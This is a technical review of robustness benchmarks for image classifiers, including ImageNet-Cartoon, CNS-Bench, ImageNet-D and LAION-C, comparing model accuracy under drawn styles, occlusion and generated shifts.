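A filter solves the problem of the missing photograph. Salvador and Oberman (2022), in *ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing*, ran ImageNet photographs through a neural network that imitates cartoons and, separately, through a simpler program that imitates coloured-pencil drawings. Every altered picture has an original with the same dog in the same pose, so a tester can compare them in pairs. Salvador and Oberman tested eight networks, all from 2022 or earlier, including these five:

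| Model | Photographs | ImageNet-Cartoon | ImageNet-Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 49.6% | 20.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 57.1% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 54.0% | 23.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 69.0% | 46.9% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.3% | 69.0% | 44.6% |

VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 are almost equally accurate on photographs but differ by more than 7 points on cartoons. All five classifiers lose far more accuracy on the pencil drawings than on the cartoons, probably because pencil strokes add a fine pattern all over the picture, while the cartoon filter mostly removes fine patterns.

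The filter keeps the dog's proportions and a simplified version of the lawn, so a classifier that relies on grass to recognise dogs can still use it. ImageNet-Cartoon therefore tests changes to surfaces and edges more than it tests cartoons as people draw them. ResNet-50 loses 22 points on it and 56 points on ImageNet-R, even though ImageNet-R has fewer classes to confuse. Changes of shape, pose and background probably account for much of the difference, but ImageNet-R also includes origami and tattoos, so the comparison is loose.

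Filters can also give every class the same mix of styles. For each of 12 collections of photographs, Mussard and colleagues used style transfer to combine 20 classes with 20 styles, which gave nearly 2.9 million pictures. Because every class appears in every style, a tester can tell whether a classifier has trouble with a particular class or a particular style.

### Generated cartoons

*CNS-Bench* generates its images with a diffusion model and uses sliders to strengthen each alteration step by step. It has 192,168 images of 100 classes, divided equally among six strengths. The 14 alterations are eight styles (cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo) and six weather or air conditions (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm). Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers on it.

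| | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-Cartoon | *CNS-Bench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Web | Web | Filtered photographs | Diffusion model with sliders |
| Classes | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Images | 30,000 | About 50,000 | One per photograph | 192,168 |
| Proportions | Often exaggerated | Often simplified | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
| Background | Often missing | Usually missing | Kept, but restyled | Mostly kept |
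| Matching unaltered picture | No | No | Yes | Yes, from the same seed |
| Adjustable strength | No | No | No | Yes |

The small number of classes seems to have little effect on how much accuracy drops. When Dünkel and colleagues repeated the snow and cartoon-style tests on a ResNet-50 with all 1,000 classes, its starting accuracy was lower, but the average drop was similar.

*CNS-Bench* also tested whether its generated pictures have anything in common with real drawings. Further training on half *CNS-Bench* images and half ImageNet photographs raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 27.3% to 37.6%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 80.2% to 78.1%. The network must have learned something from the generated pictures that also applies to real drawings. But it still got more than 60% of ImageNet-R wrong, so the generated pictures are only a partial substitute for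 real drawings.

### Gradual and sudden failures

As the snow slider goes up, a few more pictures fail at each step, whereas most cartoon-style failures happen around a scale of 1.5.

The slider could explain part of this. Snow can build up gradually, but flat colour and outlines affect the whole picture and may appear almost at once. Equal steps on the slider also don't always change the picture equally. When Dünkel and colleagues raised the slider by 0.5, the picture's measured match with the intended alteration increased in only 73% of cases.

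The results for painting style show that the slider alone can't explain sudden failures. Failures of DeiT III, a vision transformer, increase gradually in this style, while those of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, rise sharply at a slider value of 1.5. Both models received the same pictures, so the difference must come from the models.

Dünkel and colleagues suggest that models shown cartoons may switch to the ImageNet class "comic book". A classifier could keep answering "beagle" while the evidence for "comic book" grows, and change its answer only when that evidence outweighs the evidence for "beagle". It would then fail suddenly even if the picture changed gradually. Counting the wrong answers at each scale would test this directly.

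### Whether "comic book" is a wrong answer

ImageNet has no "cartoon" class, and the closest it offers is "comic book". That label is reasonable for a page with panels and speech bubbles, even if a beagle appears in every panel. It fits a single cartoon drawing of a dog on a lawn much less well.

If the aim is to find out whether the model names the subject, "comic book" has to count as an error. It is poor evidence that the model failed to recognise the dog, though, because a classifier can give only one top answer. The tester can find out more by removing "comic book" from the list and taking the best of the remaining labels $R$:

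$$\hat{y}_R = \arg\max_{c \in R}\; p(c \mid x)$$

Suppose two classifiers are shown a cartoon beagle, and both assign 50% to "comic book". The first assigns 30% to "beagle" and the second assigns 30% to "red fox". Both are wrong when all classes are included. If "comic book" is excluded, the first is right and the second is still wrong, so only the second misidentifies the dog.

ImageNet-R largely avoids the issue because "comic book" is not among its 200 classes. Testers commonly allow only those 200 answers, as *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) does, whereas *CNS-Bench* allows all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The shorter list also removes hundreds of other possible mistakes, so it raises scores for reasons unrelated to comics. This may partly explain why ResNet-50 scored 36.1% on ImageNet-R for Hendrycks and colleagues but 27.3% for Dünkel and colleagues,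 although the two networks were also trained differently.

It is better to remove only the labels that name the medium and to report the score with and without those labels. The same applies to other styles. For example, a classifier may label a plush beagle "teddy", which is also an ImageNet class.

### Which models cope best

The table gives results for seven of the *CNS-Bench* models, averaged over all 14 alterations. The last column is the relative corruption error, which compares a model's losses with AlexNet's, so lower is better.

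| Model | Unaltered | Scale 1.5 | Scale 2.5 | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 89% | 85% | 73% | 0.79 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 89% | 79% | 0.69 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87% | 82% | 69% | 0.93 |
| DeiT III-B | 91% | 88% | 79% | 0.61 |
| VMamba-B | 91% | 89% | 80% | 0.57 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 92% | 91% | 86% | 0.35 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87% | 86% | 82% | 0.23 |

The first five models were trained only on ImageNet. Dünkel and colleagues conclude that VMamba, a state-space model, is more robust than transformers and convolutional networks. State-space models read the patches of an image in sequence and keep a running summary. VMamba's lead over DeiT III is small, however. ViT-B/16 and DeiT III-B have nearly the same architecture but differ by 0.32, so the training recipe matters more here than the choice among the best architectures.

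Dünkel and colleagues compared versions of ViT-B/16 with different pre-training. Ordinary training on ImageNet labels gave a relative corruption error of 0.93. Adding a labelled collection about ten times larger reduced it to 0.72. Three methods that first learn from ImageNet pictures without labels gave 0.73 (MAE), 0.67 (MoCo v3) and 0.64 (DINO), although a second table in the same work gives 0.68 for DINO.

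Dünkel and colleagues take this as evidence that learning without labels improves robustness more than extra labelled data does. This is true of two of the three methods, but MAE does no better than the extra data. DeiT III-B also reaches 0.61 with labels alone, so training with labels can work as well if the recipe is good.

Larger models lose less accuracy too. In the DeiT III family, the relative corruption error falls from 0.75 for the smallest model to 0.57 for the second largest, and the largest does no better. But larger models are also more accurate on unaltered pictures, and after correcting for this, Dünkel and colleagues found no further benefit from size.

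For cartoon style alone, the main architectures rank in the same order at every style strength, and the gaps between them widen as the style gets stronger. The newest models in the study date from about 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 perform.

### Generative classifiers

A diffusion model can also work as a classifier. The program adds noise to the test picture and has the model remove it, once for each class, with a prompt like "A bad photo of a beagle". The class whose prompt leads to the most faithful reconstruction is the answer:

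$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{k}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert x - \tilde{x}_\theta(x_t, y_k, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $x_t$ its noisy version at noise level $t$, $y_k$ the prompt for class $k$, $\tilde{x}_\theta$ the reconstruction, and $w_t$ the weight of each noise level. The method is slow because it repeats the work for every class. Testing one such classifier on part of *CNS-Bench* took about 4,000 GPU hours, compared with about 1,000 for all the other models on the full set.

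In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) tested three image generators as classifiers on the 17 sets of altered pictures that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2021. When shape and texture conflicted, the generators classified by shape almost as consistently as people do, or more so. Shape bias was 99% for Google's Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, which is not a diffusion model. Imagen's errors also resembled human errors more closely than any other tested model's did.

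Their accuracy was good but less remarkable, averaging 71% for Imagen, 69% for Stable Diffusion and 58% for Parti. CLIP also reached 71% when it combined 80 prompts per class, and ViT-22B, a conventional classifier, reached 80%.

Dünkel and colleagues found that a diffusion classifier lost more accuracy than two vision transformers on about 12,000 snow and cartoon pictures. It lost 10.6 points on average, compared with 7 for an ordinary vision transformer and 5 for one pre-trained with MAE. The gap grew with the strength of the alteration.

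| | Jaini and colleagues | Dünkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generative models | Imagen, Stable Diffusion, Parti | DiT, a diffusion model |
| Training data | Captioned images from the web | ImageNet photographs |
| Test pictures | Sketches, silhouettes, conflicting cues, many distortions | Generated snow and cartoon scenes |
| Possible answers | Broad everyday categories | Detailed ImageNet classes |
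| Main measures | Shape bias, accuracy, similarity to human errors | Accuracy drop |

The two results are compatible. The most important difference is probably the training data, because Imagen and Stable Diffusion were trained on collections full of drawings, while DiT was trained almost entirely on photographs. Dünkel and colleagues compared DiT only with classifiers that were also trained on ImageNet, so theirs is the fairer test of whether the generative method itself helps, though it is small and covers only one generative model and two alterations.

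Jaini and colleagues suspect that the denoising step itself makes the model rely more on overall shape, since noise hides fine texture. To test this, they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on noisy pictures. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, so noise may explain some of the preference for shape. But its accuracy on the altered pictures barely improved, from 56% to 57%, despite the stronger shape bias.

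Running Stable Diffusion as a classifier on *CNS-Bench* would be inconclusive, because a version of Stable Diffusion generated those images and they might be unusually easy for it to reconstruct. Real drawings, such as those in ImageNet-R, would be a fairer test.

### Skill with drawings, or drawings in the training data

CLIP loses 5 points at the strongest *CNS-Bench* setting, while ResNet-152 loses 16. CLIP may generalize better to unfamiliar styles, or it may have seen many cartoons in training.

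The 2020 scores on ImageNet-R already pointed to the second explanation. Training on ten times as many labelled images, from a collection related to ImageNet, improved ResNet-50 by only about 1 point, while training on a billion Instagram images improved ResNeXt-101 by 33 points. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that Instagram is full of artistic renditions, and doubted that ImageNet-R's pictures were a new kind for that model. But the Instagram collection was also far larger, so this comparison could not separate the two explanations.

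Mayilvahanan and colleagues separated them by removing the drawings. They started from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images of the kind used to train CLIP, and reduced it to 200 million images by deleting near-duplicates. They labelled 19,000 images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of these to train programs that sorted the rest of the collection. At least 7.9% of the collection, about 16 million images, were renditions, and the true share may be closer to 14%. The share in ImageNet is about 1% or less.

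In an earlier study, the same group had removed only the training images that closely resembled the test pictures, and CLIP still did well on drawings. The new count showed that about 11 million renditions had stayed in the training data, so that result was weaker evidence of real skill than it had seemed.

The team then trained small CLIP models from scratch on four collections of 57 million images each. The table gives the models' average accuracy on five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions. The team had removed renditions from the photograph sets and photographs from the rendition sets.

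| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

A model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as one trained with them. On the original, uncleaned test sets, accuracy fell slightly less, from 40.7% to 22.0%, because those sets contain some photographs. The ratio between the two models' accuracies stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs does not appear to narrow the relative gap.

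Replacing 13 million photographs with clear renditions restored the full accuracy, without any ambiguous images (third row of the table). The loss of accuracy therefore did not come from the lack of ambiguous images, which the strict filter behind the photographs-only collection had also removed.

Some skill carries over from photographs. The 17.8% accuracy is far above guessing with hundreds of classes. When the team gradually added renditions to the training data, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. Models seem to learn features from photographs that also help with drawings, but they need some drawings to make good use of those features. Augmentation can provide part of the same benefit. In the 2020 results, ResNeXt-101 gained almost 10 points on ImageNet-R from training on distorted photographs, without any additional drawings.

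The experiment used much smaller models than the best current ones, and the team didn't check whether the photographs and the renditions showed the same kinds of object. If cartoons of dogs are common on the web and cartoons of radiators are rare, some of the benefit may come from training on more pictures of dogs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could not test collections of billions of images. They expect the result to hold for larger collections and other kinds of model, and their results give no reason to doubt it.

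A high score on ImageNet-R is weak evidence of how a model trained on web images will handle an unfamiliar style. A better test uses a style that the training data is unlikely to contain. *LAION-C* uses artificial distortions for the same reason.

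## Comparing the results with standard robustness benchmarks

Anyone choosing a classifier can look up its scores on several public robustness benchmarks. New images of half-hidden or cartoon dogs are worth making only if testing on them ranks models differently from those benchmarks or reveals errors that the benchmarks miss.

### What the standard benchmarks vary

ImageNet-C measures how well classifiers perform on poor-quality images. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it from ImageNet's validation photographs, using programs that add noise, blur, simulated weather or digital damage such as heavy compression, each at five strengths. The subject stays whole and in place, so the label is about as reliable as that of the original photograph.

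ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded labelled photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and used two ResNet-50 networks to filter out the easy ones. They discarded a photograph if either network classified it correctly in any of ten crops or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs. The team then limited how often the same mistake could appear, which reduced these to 1,452, and picked 80 clear ones by hand. They estimate that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly.

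ObjectNet contains 50,000 photographs that paid workers took with a phone app, following instructions to vary the background, rotation and viewpoint. Of its 313 classes, 113 match ImageNet classes. Borji (2023), in *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)*, recounts that classifiers first scored 40 to 45% lower on it than on ImageNet. Cropping the images to the object improved performance by 20 to 30%, so the surroundings caused much of the difficulty.

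OOD-CV separates the causes of difficulty. In *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched the web for pictures of ten everyday classes with phrases such as "car+hotdog" and "motorbike+batman". They kept pictures that were unusual in only one way compared with the training photographs. For occlusion, they pasted animals, plants and people over 40 to 60% of each object. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50.

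| What is unusual | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.9% | |
| Pose | 76.1% | 7.8 points |
| Weather | 71.5% | 12.4 points |
| Shape | 68.7% | 15.2 points |
| Texture | 67.6% | 16.3 points |
| Context | 65.1% | 18.8 points |
| Occlusion | 58.5% | 25.4 points |

The order of the drops means little, because nobody has matched the severity of the changes. Hiding half of a car may be a bigger change than photographing it in the rain. The results for combinations are more informative. If the effects of unusual pose and unusual context added up, the combined drop would be 26.6 points, but it was 40.4. A made-to-order test that alters one thing at a time may therefore underestimate the errors on real pictures, where several things are often unusual at once.

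### How made-to-order images compare

| Images | Control | Realism | Coverage | Cost | Certainty of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Exact, with five strengths | Low | All 1,000 classes, but mostly changes of image quality | Very low | High |
| ImageNet-A | None over the cause of the difficulty | Real photographs | 200 classes | Months of work by graduate students | High, after checks by hand |
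| ObjectNet | Several factors vary together | Real photographs | 113 ImageNet classes, mostly indoor scenes | 5,982 workers | Fairly high, with some disputed labels |
| OOD-CV | One factor at a time, without graded strengths | Real photographs, except for the pasted occluders | 10 classes, six factors | About 2,000 hours of annotation | High |
| Generated to order | One factor at a time, with sliders for strength, though other details may change | Fairly high | Any class and style that the generator can draw | Mostly computing time | Low until someone filters the pictures |

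Dünkel and colleagues compare sources of test images by whether they are realistic, extend easily to new classes and shifts, and let the tester adjust the strength of a shift. They find that only their own sliders meet all three criteria. They do not compare how certain the labels are, the criterion on which generated images do worst.

None of the four standard benchmarks tests missing parts or isolates a drawn style. Only OOD-CV isolates occlusion, and its occluders are also made for the purpose. Testers interested in these alterations need pictures from outside the four benchmarks, but the benchmark scores might still predict which model will do best on them.

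### When ordinary accuracy already gives the ranking

Recht and colleagues found that models' accuracy on their new photographs followed a straight line when plotted against accuracy on the old ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers, and found many more such lines. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs, accuracy on ordinary photographs accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy under artificial fog. Training a model for longer, or on more pictures of the same kind, changed both accuracies but kept the model on the line.

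Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used the line to define effective robustness. Let $\text{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the changed one. The function $\beta$ gives the accuracy on the changed test that is usual for a model with a given standard accuracy. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and the usual result:

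$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

To find $\beta$, they fit a line to models that had no special training for robustness. They first convert each accuracy to the logarithm of its odds, because accuracy has little room to change near 0% or 100%:

$$\log\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = a\,\log\frac{x}{1-x} + b$$

Suppose the fit for a set of cartoon dogs gives $a = 1$ and $b = \log(3/7)$. The odds of a correct answer on a cartoon are then 3/7 of the odds on a photograph. A model with 80% accuracy on photographs has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 1.71 to 1 on cartoons, or 63% accuracy. The table shows the same calculation for four models.

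| Model | Photographs | Cartoons | Accuracy drop | Usual accuracy on cartoons | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 79% | 11 points | 79% | 0 |
| B | 85% | 62% | 23 points | 71% | −9 points |
| C | 80% | 72% | 8 points | 63% | +9 points |
| D | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 50% | 0 |

A and D are both on the line and rank in the same order on cartoons as on photographs, so A's much smaller accuracy drop doesn't show that it is more robust. The cartoons add new information about B and C, which switch places in the ranking. The line is worth finding once because it shows how much accuracy an ordinary model loses. After that, testing another ordinary model on the same cartoons adds almost nothing.

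Taori and colleagues add that effective robustness alone does not make a change in training worthwhile, because a method can raise a model above the line and still lower its accuracy on both tests. They therefore also report how much the method raises or lowers the model's accuracy on the changed test.

### When the line breaks

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of when to expect a line. Two classes form two clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also moves them in a random direction. A linear classifier whose training had nothing to do with that direction then approximately satisfies

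$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$, the probit function, stretches the accuracy scale much as the log-odds do. The approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows.

The link between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted images depends on the shift being unrelated to the models. If someone chooses the shift after seeing where the models fail, two models with the same ordinary accuracy can get very different scores. A model can also score higher than its ordinary accuracy predicts if its pretraining data contained the shift, as when a model trained on web images, which include cartoons, is tested on cartoons.

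The linear relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy after a shift can also fail for other reasons. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar tissue slides scored from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new hospital. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy under plain random noise, but 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse after the shift.

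Ordinary accuracy seems to be a good guide to how well a classifier handles real occlusions. The 14 set-ups that Kassaw and colleagues tested on IRUO ranked in almost the same order by accuracy when more than half of the subject was hidden. Ordinary accuracy is a less reliable guide for scattered occluders. Van Woerden and colleagues tested two CLIP models that were equally accurate on clear pictures, and one kept far more of its accuracy than the other under tiny grey dots.

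Models also depart from the line on drawn styles, mainly those trained on large collections. Taori and colleagues found an effective robustness of up to 29 points on ImageNet-R and only about 2 points on the photographs that Recht and colleagues collected. In *CNS-Bench*, an ordinary ViT-B/16 and a larger CLIP model are equally accurate on unaltered pictures, but CLIP leads by 13 points at the strongest setting. The five models trained only on ImageNet that the previous section compared rank in nearly the same order at that setting as on unaltered pictures. A tester comparing only such models therefore learns little new about their order from the averages on altered pictures, but needs those pictures to compare them with web-trained models.

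ImageNet-C can't replace these tests. Taori and colleagues measured the effective robustness of more than a hundred models to image corruptions and to new photographs, and found a correlation of only 0.24 between the two. The correlation between resistance to adversarial perturbations and effective robustness to new photographs was −0.05. Results on some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, were better predictors, but training on those corruptions did not make models much more robust to new photographs.

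### ImageNet-D

*ImageNet-D* reports some of the largest accuracy drops on generated pictures. Zhang and colleagues combined 113 object classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, changing either the background, the texture or the material in each picture. Typical prompts are "A backpack in the wheat field" and "A knitted backpack". The benchmark therefore has little bearing on occlusion, missing parts or cartoons, although its textures and materials are related to the tests of surface detail.

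The initial synthetic images were easy for CLIP ViT-L/14, which correctly named 95.8% of those with unusual backgrounds, 94.0% of those with unusual textures and 93.8% of those with unusual materials. By comparison, it scored 74.6% on ImageNet photographs and 66.9% on ObjectNet.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the pictures that four models all got wrong. Three of the four were CLIP models, including ViT-L/14 itself, and the fourth was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. After the human check, 4,835 pictures remained, and 3,764 of them had unusual backgrounds. The final set produced these results:

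| Model | ImageNet | *ImageNet-D* |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 62.8% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 67.7% | 12.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7% | 9.3% |
| CLIP with ResNet-101 | 62.5% | 22.0% |
| CLIP with ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA, choosing between two labels | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4, choosing between two labels | 88.8% | 72.0% |

The scores of the two VLMs are even harder to interpret than the others, because the wrong option was always the incorrect class ranked highest by CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the models used to filter the images.

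Zhang and colleagues also tested training methods that make a ResNet-50 more robust to ImageNet-C. The best of them, DeepAugment, cut the corruption error from 81.7 to 70.3, but accuracy on *ImageNet-D* fell from 10.2% to 9.4%. They conclude that ImageNet-C does not represent robustness to this kind of picture. Their conclusion agrees with the weak correlations that Taori and colleagues found, but this experiment gives it little support. One of the filtering models was a ResNet-50, so the selection probably kept accuracy low for every ResNet-50, however it was trained.

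A further experiment added about 111,000 generated pictures to the training data of a small ResNet, using only pictures that the filtering models had classified correctly. This raised the network's accuracy on ObjectNet, which consists of real photographs, from 21.5% to 26.1%. Adding the same number of extra ImageNet photographs instead raised it to 24.8%.

### What selection by failure does to a score

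Suppose a tester generates 10,000 pictures, and the filtering models all fail on 300 of them. A new classifier gets 9,400 of the 10,000 right, an accuracy of 94%. If 240 of its 600 errors are among the 300 pictures that the tester keeps, it scores 20% on the benchmark. Another classifier with 94% accuracy shares only 150 errors with the filtering models, and scores 50%. In general,

$$\text{accuracy on the kept pictures} = 1 - \frac{\text{errors shared with the filtering models}}{\text{number of pictures kept}}$$

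The benchmark score mainly reflects how similar a classifier's mistakes are to those of the filtering models. It does not show how common the mistakes are, because the scores on the kept pictures could be identical whether the filtering models failed on 3% of all the pictures or 30%. The filtering models score zero because the benchmark keeps only pictures they misclassified.

Zhang and colleagues showed the size of this effect by applying the same filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs with unaltered backgrounds and textures.

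| Model | All ImageNet photographs | ImageNet photographs after the filter | *ImageNet-D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

Selection alone lowered accuracy further than *ImageNet-D* did, so ResNet-101's fall from 67.7% to 12.6% is not evidence that unusual backgrounds, textures or materials lower its accuracy. A fair estimate of their effect would require the model's accuracy on the whole pool of images before selection, or on a random sample of that pool.

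Zhang and colleagues interpret the same table differently. They wanted to know whether generated pictures could provide a test set that stays difficult for untested models as well as photographs do. They increased the number of filtering models from one to eight and measured the accuracy of three other models on the remaining pictures. Accuracy fell as they added filtering models, though more slowly after four. They conclude that models share many failures, so pictures that fool several known models will often fool a new one.

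The evidence for shared failures is good, but some of the new models are closely related to the models used for filtering. CLIP with ViT-B/16 has the same training data as the three CLIP models in the filter, and LLaVA's vision encoder is a CLIP ViT-L/14. The 9.3% for ViT-L/16 is better evidence because that model belongs to neither family.

VGG-19 and CLIP with ResNet-101 have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but CLIP scores twice as high on *ImageNet-D*. This probably reflects a real difference, because three of the four models used to filter the images were CLIP models, which should have lowered CLIP's score. However, Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a CLIP-type text encoder, so its images may be easier for CLIP to classify.

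### ImageNet-A and the models that came after it

ImageNet-A has the same problem, which affects model rankings. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 score little better on ImageNet-A than the 0.5% expected from guessing. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, the curve steepens sharply, and each additional percentage point on ImageNet brings at least 8 on ImageNet-A. Benchmarks whose images weren't selected because a model misclassified them show no such change in slope. Taori and colleagues conclude that selecting images this way doesn't necessarily produce a harder test, since later models closed the gap quickly.

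Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the filter is useful because it removes pictures that a model can classify using a shortcut, such as a typical background. They found that the remaining pictures were also difficult for other model designs. A DenseNet-121 scored about 2% and DeiT-small, a vision transformer, scored 19.0%, while ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal photographs of the same classes. Labeling errors probably don't explain the low scores, since human accuracy on these pictures is about 90%.

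Borji objects that test sets like ImageNet-A measure the worst case and underestimate models. His test set, D2O, mixes easy and difficult pictures, including drawings and generated images. The best classifier he tested scored about 60% on D2O and 40% on ImageNet-A pictures from the classes the two sets share. When he cropped the ImageNet-A pictures to the object, accuracy rose in every class, so clutter explains part of the difficulty. But D2O isn't a neutral sample either, since he looked for odd examples when collecting it.

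A tester who wants difficult pictures can avoid most of these problems by also publishing the accuracy on the whole unfiltered pool. Applying the same filter to unaltered pictures, as Zhang and colleagues did, helps too. If the altered pictures are still harder than the unaltered ones after the same selection, the alteration is a more plausible cause of the difficulty.

### Generated weather and real weather

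To compare generated pictures directly with a standard benchmark, Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training photographs, then tested it on OOD-CV's photographs of real fog, rain and snow and on *CNS-Bench* pictures of the same classes. Its accuracy on the generated pictures fell only at high slider settings, most of all for fog, and remained higher than on the real ones.

They suspect that OOD-CV's photographs differ from the training set in more than the weather, for example in size, noise and image quality. If so, the generated pictures give a better estimate of the effect of weather alone. But the generated weather may also be milder than real weather, or generated pictures may be easier to classify in general, as the full *ImageNet-D* pool was for CLIP. Comparing accuracy drops would be more informative than comparing accuracy levels, because the network may have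 started from different levels on the two kinds of picture. The team also shows that some generated pictures closely resemble real ones from OOD-CV, which is encouraging but gives little evidence of how a classifier will perform on them.

Testing each alteration at several strengths can reveal changes in model ranking that a benchmark with only one strength would miss. In *CNS-Bench*, the ordinary vision transformer falls from first to last as the painting style gets stronger, so a tester using only weak paintings would recommend a different model from one using only strong paintings. Several other alterations also change the ranking. *CNS-Bench* improves on OOD-CV by grading the strength of its changes. ImageNet-C also has graded strengths, so the advantage of *CNS-Bench* over that benchmark is the kind of change it tests.

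### LAION-C and the ageing of benchmarks

ImageNet-C tested models on unfamiliar kinds of images when they were trained only on ImageNet. Web collections contain plenty of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed images, so if a model is trained on them, its training data already includes much of what the benchmark tests. Li and colleagues easily found such images in LAION. They also used the Fréchet inception distance to measure how much the collections differ. It was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and their own *LAION-C*.

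*LAION-C* applies six artificial distortions, each at five strengths, to 4,368 ImageNet photographs:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar average colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- Glitch shifts blocks of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.
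- Geometric shapes covers the picture with circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers covers it with small patches of other photographs.

Geometric shapes and stickers are severe occlusion tests. The shapes hide 62% of the object at the weakest setting and 93% at the strongest, and the stickers hide 66% to 92%.

Nineteen people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 broad classes, so guessing would give about 6% accuracy. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G is a very large vision transformer.

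| Distortion | EVA-G | EVA-02 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 28.0% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | 53.6% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 18.8% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitch | 70.8% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 20.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Checkerboard | 97.2% | 93.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 23.4% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
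| Shapes | 81.0% | 76.4% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 21.2% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 40.6% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 7.0% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| All six | 67.5% | 66.8% | 54.1% | 50.2% | 19.9% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

The best models beat the best person overall because of their large leads on checkerboard, shapes and stickers. They are about level on the other three distortions. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024 and are several generations old, so the VLMs of late 2026 would probably score much higher.

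A high score on stickers doesn't prove that a model recognises the hidden object. Li and colleagues think that some models use the background visible between the stickers. When GPT-4o and Gemini were wrong, they often named something shown on a sticker, much as a classifier may name a fence instead of the dog behind it. The team suggests that models such as EVA cope well because they learned by filling in hidden patches of images. This doesn't easily explain the results for BEiT v2, which learned in a similar way. Its large version scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on shapes.

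Low accuracy could also mean that a distortion destroys the information needed to classify the image correctly. To check, Li and colleagues trained a large vision transformer on pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 25% to 67% on stickers. Much of the information was therefore still there, though some of it may have been in the background.

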